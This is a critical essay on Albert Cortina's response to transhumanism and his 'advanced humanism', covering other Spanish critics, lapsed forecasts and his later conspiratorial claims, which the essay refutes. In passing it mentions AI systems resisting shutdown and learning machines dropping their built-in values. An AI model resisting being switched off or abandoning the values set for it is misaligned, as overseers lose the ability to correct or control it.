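The stronger claims in the paper are other people's, though readers can easily mistake them for Cortina's. The philosopher Jordi Pigem calls artificial intelligence an oxymoron and says that machines only calculate. The futurist Jordi Serra del Pino thinks that artificial life, if it ever arrives, will be the dominant species on Earth. Cortina does not choose between these very different views. Pigem's claim is hard to test, because he could describe anything a machine achieved as calculation.

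### Two other Spanish critics

Diéguez rejects the fixed human nature that many critics of transhumanism defend. He told Catalán that evolutionary biology gives little support to a permanent set of properties that technology must never touch. He thinks society needs agreed criteria for what to change, but should be able to revise them, since nobody knows what later generations will value. He opposes both a free market in enhancements and a total ban. Cortina's case-by-case approach would often lead to similar decisions, but Diéguez can explain them to people who do not accept natural law. Diéguez also wants strong regulation of AI, modelled on the European Union's law, so that a few executives in Silicon Valley do not decide the future for everyone.

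The philosopher Adela Cortina, an emeritus professor at the University of Valencia who shares Albert Cortina's surname, is harsher. In her view, transhumanists move from real advances, such as longer lives and better tools, to immortality and superintelligence as if the same evidence supported both. Adela Cortina (2022), in *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo*, calls a "scientific utopia" simply a deception. Following Jürgen Habermas, she suspects that such promises serve companies seeking money and power. She wants the people affected by a technology to decide on it together, with reliable information. She grounds dignity in people's recognition of one another as partners in dialogue, so her argument does not depend on belief in God.

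Her demand for reliable information counts against Albert Cortina's method too. He also wanted citizens to decide, but in his paper he repeats pages of forecasts and rarely asks what evidence supports them. A public that learns about transhumanism this way may debate promises that nobody can keep.

Adela Cortina also takes up the question about goals that he left unanswered. Bostrom advised building values into superintelligent machines. She objects that machines able to learn for themselves might drop those values, and people could then do little about it. She concludes that nobody can have a duty to create such unpredictable beings, especially while the same money could relieve poverty. Her argument answers the claim of a "moral duty" better than any in the Santander paper, but it is weaker against Bostrom's actual definition, which contains no such duty.

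### The forecasts in late 2026

Albert Cortina's paper gives its clearest dates for Avatar 2045, a project of the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov. The plan was for people to be using affordable, brain-controlled android bodies by 2020, and for a life-support system to keep a human brain alive and connect it to a robot by 2025. Both dates have passed and neither technology exists. The later stages are to transfer a person's consciousness to an artificial body by 2035 and to create holographic bodies by 2045. As Diéguez described the field in 2025, brain interfaces help severely paralysed patients communicate through a computer. He expects mind uploading to remain science fiction. Cortina himself wrote "Science fiction? Perhaps", and in El País he and Serra called cybernetic immortality utopian.

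De Grey's programme has done better, though slowly. Diéguez reported that researchers had rejuvenated mice and other animals, that trials in people had so far produced modest results, and that companies such as Altos Labs were spending billions on the work. He said many scientists accept that people could live to 150 or beyond.

Progress has been fastest in computing. When Albert Cortina wrote, the United States was planning a machine capable of a quintillion calculations per second, and it had one by 2022. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is still nearly two decades away, but AI systems now often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Adela Cortina thought it extremely improbable, or rather impossible, that machines would reach a general intelligence like ours.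 Her prediction about what they could do looks much weaker than it did in 2022. She also thought they would only simulate feelings, but that is a claim about consciousness, which these achievements do not settle. The question Albert Cortina borrowed from science fiction is now an ordinary engineering problem. AI companies test their models for unintended goals, though their methods are still unreliable.

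## Advanced humanism and his public role since 2017

Cortina proposes advanced humanism as an alternative to transhumanism. He accepts technology within limits based on human dignity, a universal ethics and openness to the transcendent. In 2015 he and Serra had only asked how people might build such a humanism. In 2017 Cortina gave his answer in *Humanismo avanzado para una sociedad biotecnológica*, a book he wrote alone and published with Teconté.

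The Italian bookseller Libreria Coletti describes the book as a popular guide to living in a biotechnological society without losing the human essence. Díez Bosch (2017) summarised it for the Catholic website Aleteia in *Humanismo avanzado, la propuesta para contrarrestar el posthumanismo*. Cortina expected people to share their cities soon with cyborgs and with robots that the law treats as persons, and he wanted schools, lawmakers and religious traditions to prepare for this. He still supported human enhancement, with limits. He reverses the transhumanist symbol H+ ("humanity plus") to +H ("more human").

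### From principles to rules

Cortina starts from the view that the human being is an immortal soul incarnate in a body, as he said in *Queda lejos el mundo feliz de la inmortalidad cibernética*, an interview with Constenla (2018) for El Correo Gallego. If he is right, a laboratory that copied a brain's contents onto a computer would not have preserved the person, because the soul would not be in the copy. But this belief is not enough to decide whether the laboratory may make the copy. It is even less help in judging a memory implant, which leaves soul and body together.

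He came closer to a working rule in *Cyberimmortality* (2024), an article for the Catholic news outlet Exaudi. There he applies his usual distinction to brain-computer interfaces, accepting them for restoring a lost ability but leaving open whether healthy people may use them. A company could therefore make an implant for paralysed patients without knowing whether it could sell one to a healthy customer.

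Cortina expects natural law to supply the limits. In the tradition he follows, it is a moral order that reason can discover in nature, and the laws that parliaments pass (positive law) rest on it. He repeated this in a February 2020 article for the Italian review Frontiere, adding that natural law identifies the common good "in each moment and situation". A legislator would therefore have to check every bill on technology against natural law and refuse whatever crossed an absolute limit. Cortina does not list those limits or say who would rule on a disputed case, though he was far more exact about landscape charters. The article's one definite prohibition, the ban on germline modification, is in a quotation from Serra. Two legislators who believed in natural law could still vote differently on a drug that improves healthy students' memory.

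Cortina draws on Pope Francis's *Laudato si'* for the idea of integral ecology, which treats damage to nature and harm to people as one problem. *Technocratic Paradigm vs. Comprehensive Human Development*, which he wrote for Exaudi in June 2024, traces the idea through three popes. Paul VI saw that people were becoming instruments of technology, Benedict XVI called for "integral human development", and Francis criticised a "deviant anthropocentrism" that treats nature as shapeless material for us to use up. Cortina applies this to the body, and thinks that someone who sees a forest as raw material will soon see human beings the same way.

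This is the easiest of his principles to turn into law, and it does not depend on belief in a soul. A parliament could require developers of a new technology to report how much energy and minerals it uses and how it affects workers before it is approved, much as Catalan law requires impact studies for building projects. Cortina knows those studies well, but he does not propose an equivalent for laboratories.

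"Spiritual intelligence" is much harder to use. Cortina told Constenla that people have emotional, intellectual and spiritual intelligence, and that we will need more of the spiritual kind to keep human intelligence above AI. *Transhumanism and Prophetic Knowledge* (Cortina, 2025) defines it as the capacity to situate oneself in relation to the cosmos. He attributes this definition to the psychologist Howard Gardner, whose list of eight intelligences does not include a spiritual one. For Christians, he writes, it amounts to reason illuminated by faith and grace. A legislator could give schools more time for philosophy or silence but could not supply grace by law, and grace cannot be measured in a laboratory.

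It is also unclear what keeping human intelligence "above" AI means. If Cortina means that people have a depth machines lack, nothing a machine does can threaten that depth. If he means that people should stay in charge, a rich inner life will not help them switch off a system that resists being switched off. He told Constenla that an AI able to make its own decisions consciously was still far off.

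His most political proposal is a universal declaration of human values, a few principles for the whole world to share when dealing with technology and global government. In *Transhumanismo*, an interview for the magazine of the Catholic religious community Hogar de la Madre, he also asked for scientific criteria and legal regulation, and warned that leaving these technologies unregulated could be very dangerous. He did not say which values the declaration would contain, who would write it, or what it would add to the 1948 declaration of human rights, which he also invokes. Governments could sign it without changing their policies, a risk he had recognised in landscape charters.

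### A universal ethics and a contested soul

A universal ethics has to give reasons to people who do not believe in an immortal soul. Besides atheists, these include Buddhists, who traditionally deny that anyone has a permanent soul. Thubten Wangchen, a Tibetan Buddhist monk, contributed to the 2015 book.

In *Transhumanism and Prophetic Knowledge*, first published in Frontiere in November 2019, Cortina fairly reports Antonio Diéguez's objection that appeals to a natural order cannot persuade anyone who doubts that such an order exists. He replies that Christian theologians should therefore be discussing how human nature will change with the Millennium, Christ's long reign on earth after his return. This does not answer Diéguez, who was asking for reasons an unbeliever could accept. Many Catholics may not accept the reply either, since the Church's catechism rejects the expectation of a messianic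 kingdom within history.

The 2017 book contains a better answer, which is that people can accept the ethics for different reasons if it brings together values that many religious and humanist traditions have already reached. A Buddhist and a Catholic can then oppose the same abuse without agreeing about the soul. Cortina told Gómez (2021), in *¿A dónde lleva el Transhumanismo?*, that the challenges of technology should unite everyone of good will. On this approach, though, the soul is only his own reason for accepting the ethics, and other people can leave it out, as Adela Cortina does.

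Cortina's advanced humanism has become more explicitly Catholic. Díez Bosch noted in 2017 that he already saw Christian humanism as its foundation. By June 2024 he was basing it on Christian anthropology, Catholic social doctrine and Catholic eschatology (the Church's teaching on the last things), and he no longer mentioned the other traditions. His position is now more consistent, but it has lost most of its claim to be universal.

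Christian belief does not settle the limits either. *Immortality*, another of Cortina's texts from 2019 (Cortina, 2025), describes the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, a fervent Christian who thought science should abolish death and then physically resurrect everyone who had ever lived. He believed it would be unjust for the living to become immortal and leave their ancestors dead. His younger contemporary Vladimir Soloviev shared his belief in the resurrection, but objected that the way to the Kingdom of God is religious, not scientific, and that Fyodorov risked losing sight of God behind human achievements. Cortina's view is close to Soloviev's.

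### His audiences

Cortina has presented these ideas mainly to Catholic, academic and professional audiences. In June 2017 he led an after-work discussion at Blanquerna's communication faculty in Barcelona on whether transhumanism is a utopia or a dystopia (Catalunya Religió, 2017). On 13 December he gave a free lecture at the Círculo Ecuestre, a private club in the same city. The club's invitation, *Globalización tecnológica*, lists two discussants: Pilar Fernández Bozal, dean of law at the International University of Catalonia (UIC), and Jaume Lanaspa, a trustee of the "la Caixa" banking foundation.

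He also taught a class for law undergraduates at UIC Barcelona. According to the university's undated notice *Albert Cortina describes the key to advanced humanism*, he described digital, biological and space revolutions that transhumanists want to use to transform human nature. He set ecological, humanist and spiritual revolutions against these, and called the three together advanced humanism. The notice mentions human rights and democracy but no particular statute.

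He spoke to a more mixed audience on 11 July 2024 at Medialab Matadero, a public arts centre in Madrid. He shared a round table on immortality with the architect Igor Bragado and with María Blasco, who studies ageing and was then scientific director of Spain's national cancer research centre. His article about the event recounts a conversation he had beforehand with an unnamed transhumanist, who predicted that people would become "cybernetic deities" and that unenhanced humans would seem to them like houseplants. The article does not report what Blasco said. Cortina criticises the transhumanist's ideas patiently, but few scientists who work on extending life would say they share them.

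### From open questions to a "globalist agenda"

In 2013 Cortina asked where technology might lead and left the answer open. He and Serra later condensed their book into ten questions, including whether humans, transhumans and posthumans could live together in harmony. He reprinted all ten in his 2020 article, but near its start he declared that the "globalist agenda" of transhumanism was being carried out "unstoppably". His evidence was a list of technologies entering our bodies and minds, including nanotechnology, AI and robotics. These technologies exist, but the list does not show that anyone coordinates them. Calling the agenda unstoppable also undercuts the hope he expresses in the rest of the article that democracies will set limits.

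Cortina's tone varied rather than darkening steadily. In April 2018 he told Constenla that cybernetic immortality was a long way off and that he chose hope over fear. In the Hogar de la Madre interview, from about the same time, he said that ideologies like transhumanism begin gently and voluntarily and end up totalitarian and compulsory for all. The audience may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because Frontiere, which published his most alarming article, describes itself as a review of "geoculture" and not as a devotional magazine.

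Several of his later claims exaggerate real facts. He told Hogar de la Madre that some Swedish companies require their workers to have a microchip, and compared this with the mark of the beast in the Book of Revelation, without which nobody can buy or sell. Swedish workers did get such implants, notably at the Epicenter office hub in Stockholm, but they volunteered for them. He also said that NASA, Google, Facebook and Apple belonged to Singularity University in California. The connection was much looser than that: Google helped to fund the university, and its campus was at a NASA site.

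In *Transhumanism and Prophetic Knowledge*, Cortina cites "Cyborg Soldier 2050", a 2019 Pentagon study, and writes that its experts propose linking soldiers' brains to machines. The study forecast what might be feasible by 2050 and what problems that would raise, so it is good evidence of military interest but not of a programme to build such soldiers.

Other parts of that article have no such basis. Cortina relies heavily on the Mexican theologian Alberto Villasana for the idea that a technocratic world government is taking shape according to a plan. He repeats without question the story that this plan, which sets out three world wars, appears in an 1871 letter from the American Freemason Albert Pike to Giuseppe Mazzini, as head of the Illuminati. Nobody has ever produced this letter, and the Bavarian authorities had suppressed the Illuminati in the 1780s.

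He then asks whether the Antichrist will use superintelligence to dominate humanity. He thinks the mark of the beast could well be a microchip, but grants that it need not be. He bases his portrait of the Antichrist on Revelation and a story by Soloviev. These texts are not evidence about what governments or companies are doing, though a believer may find meaning in them.

In November 2021 he told Gómez that transhumanism was presenting itself as the ideology of a post-pandemic "New World Order". He pointed to TransVision, a transhumanist summit held that October at Madrid's college of physicians, where the agenda was to extend life indefinitely. He accepted that serious scientists study ageing, but objected to the promise of immortality and to the organisers' search for public money and official backing. He added that people in "globalist forums" saw the pandemic as a chance to speed up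 their plan, but he named no forum. The summit is evidence of a movement still looking for support rather than one that already runs the world.

The same mixture appears in his talk to a meeting of Spanish bishops and theologians on 4–5 June 2024. According to Exaudi's *A look at Transhumanism from Theology* (2024), he discussed subjects that a secular parliament might also debate, namely automation, the capture of personal data and "algocracy", or government by algorithm. He also gave the bishops texts by the transhumanists Max More and Nick Bostrom so they could read the other side. But his topics also included "cultural neo-Marxism", the "great reset" and the 2030 Agenda. The 2030 Agenda is a set of United Nations goals on matters such as poverty, health and climate, and none of them concerns turning people into posthumans. Later that month he described transhumanism as in accord with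 a "globalitarianism" that draws on the 2030 Agenda, and proposed a Christian "2033 agenda" to mark two thousand years since the Redemption.

### Since 2022

Cortina remains director of DTUM, according to the note beneath his Exaudi articles. Exaudi's staff introduced him in 2024 as a professor at UIC. *Humanismo avanzado* is the most recent of the four books that Gómez's magazine, Ciudad Nueva, presented in 2021. Since then he has reached the public mostly through Catholic media. Exaudi's *Technology* page lists an HM Televisión discussion of virtue ethics with Alfredo Marcos in April 2024. An Exaudi index has five articles under his name from 2024 and 2025, including one on a congress about Garabandal, a Spanish village where four girls reported visions of the Virgin Mary in the 1960s.

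Both articles from 2025 are reissues of texts from 2019. The one on immortality has a new opening about a recorded conversation in which Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussed organ transplants and longer lives. The one on prophecy still contains the Pike letter. Exaudi's staff, not Cortina, signed *Exploring Transhumanism*, a favourable account of the 2015 book. Exaudi's *Ethics and Technology* page dates the piece to 8 July 2024. Because Exaudi also publishes Cortina, the piece is not an independent review.

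His latest confirmed appearance was in late May 2026, when he discussed *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, on the Catalan Catholic station Ràdio Estel. In *Magnifica humanitas*, Sanz Carrera (2026) summed up the encyclical's main idea as the claim that technological development is truly human only when it serves the person and does not replace him. Cortina had defined advanced humanism in nearly the same terms, and he welcomed the document.

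Exaudi's *Was it building a digital Tower of Babel?* quotes Cortina as saying on the radio that the Pope's view is not technophobic and that the Church opposes neither science nor progress. He criticised some digital libertarians for their "idolatry" of unregulated technology. He compared AI to a car, which is extremely useful but certain to end in disaster at 200 kilometres an hour, and said that AI can help people but will never replace them. The quoted remarks do not mention chatbots or any particular law, although the European Union's AI Act had been in force since August 2024. Cortina has not yet proposed rules for AI as specific as the speed limits, driving tests and crash standards that legislators used to make cars safer.
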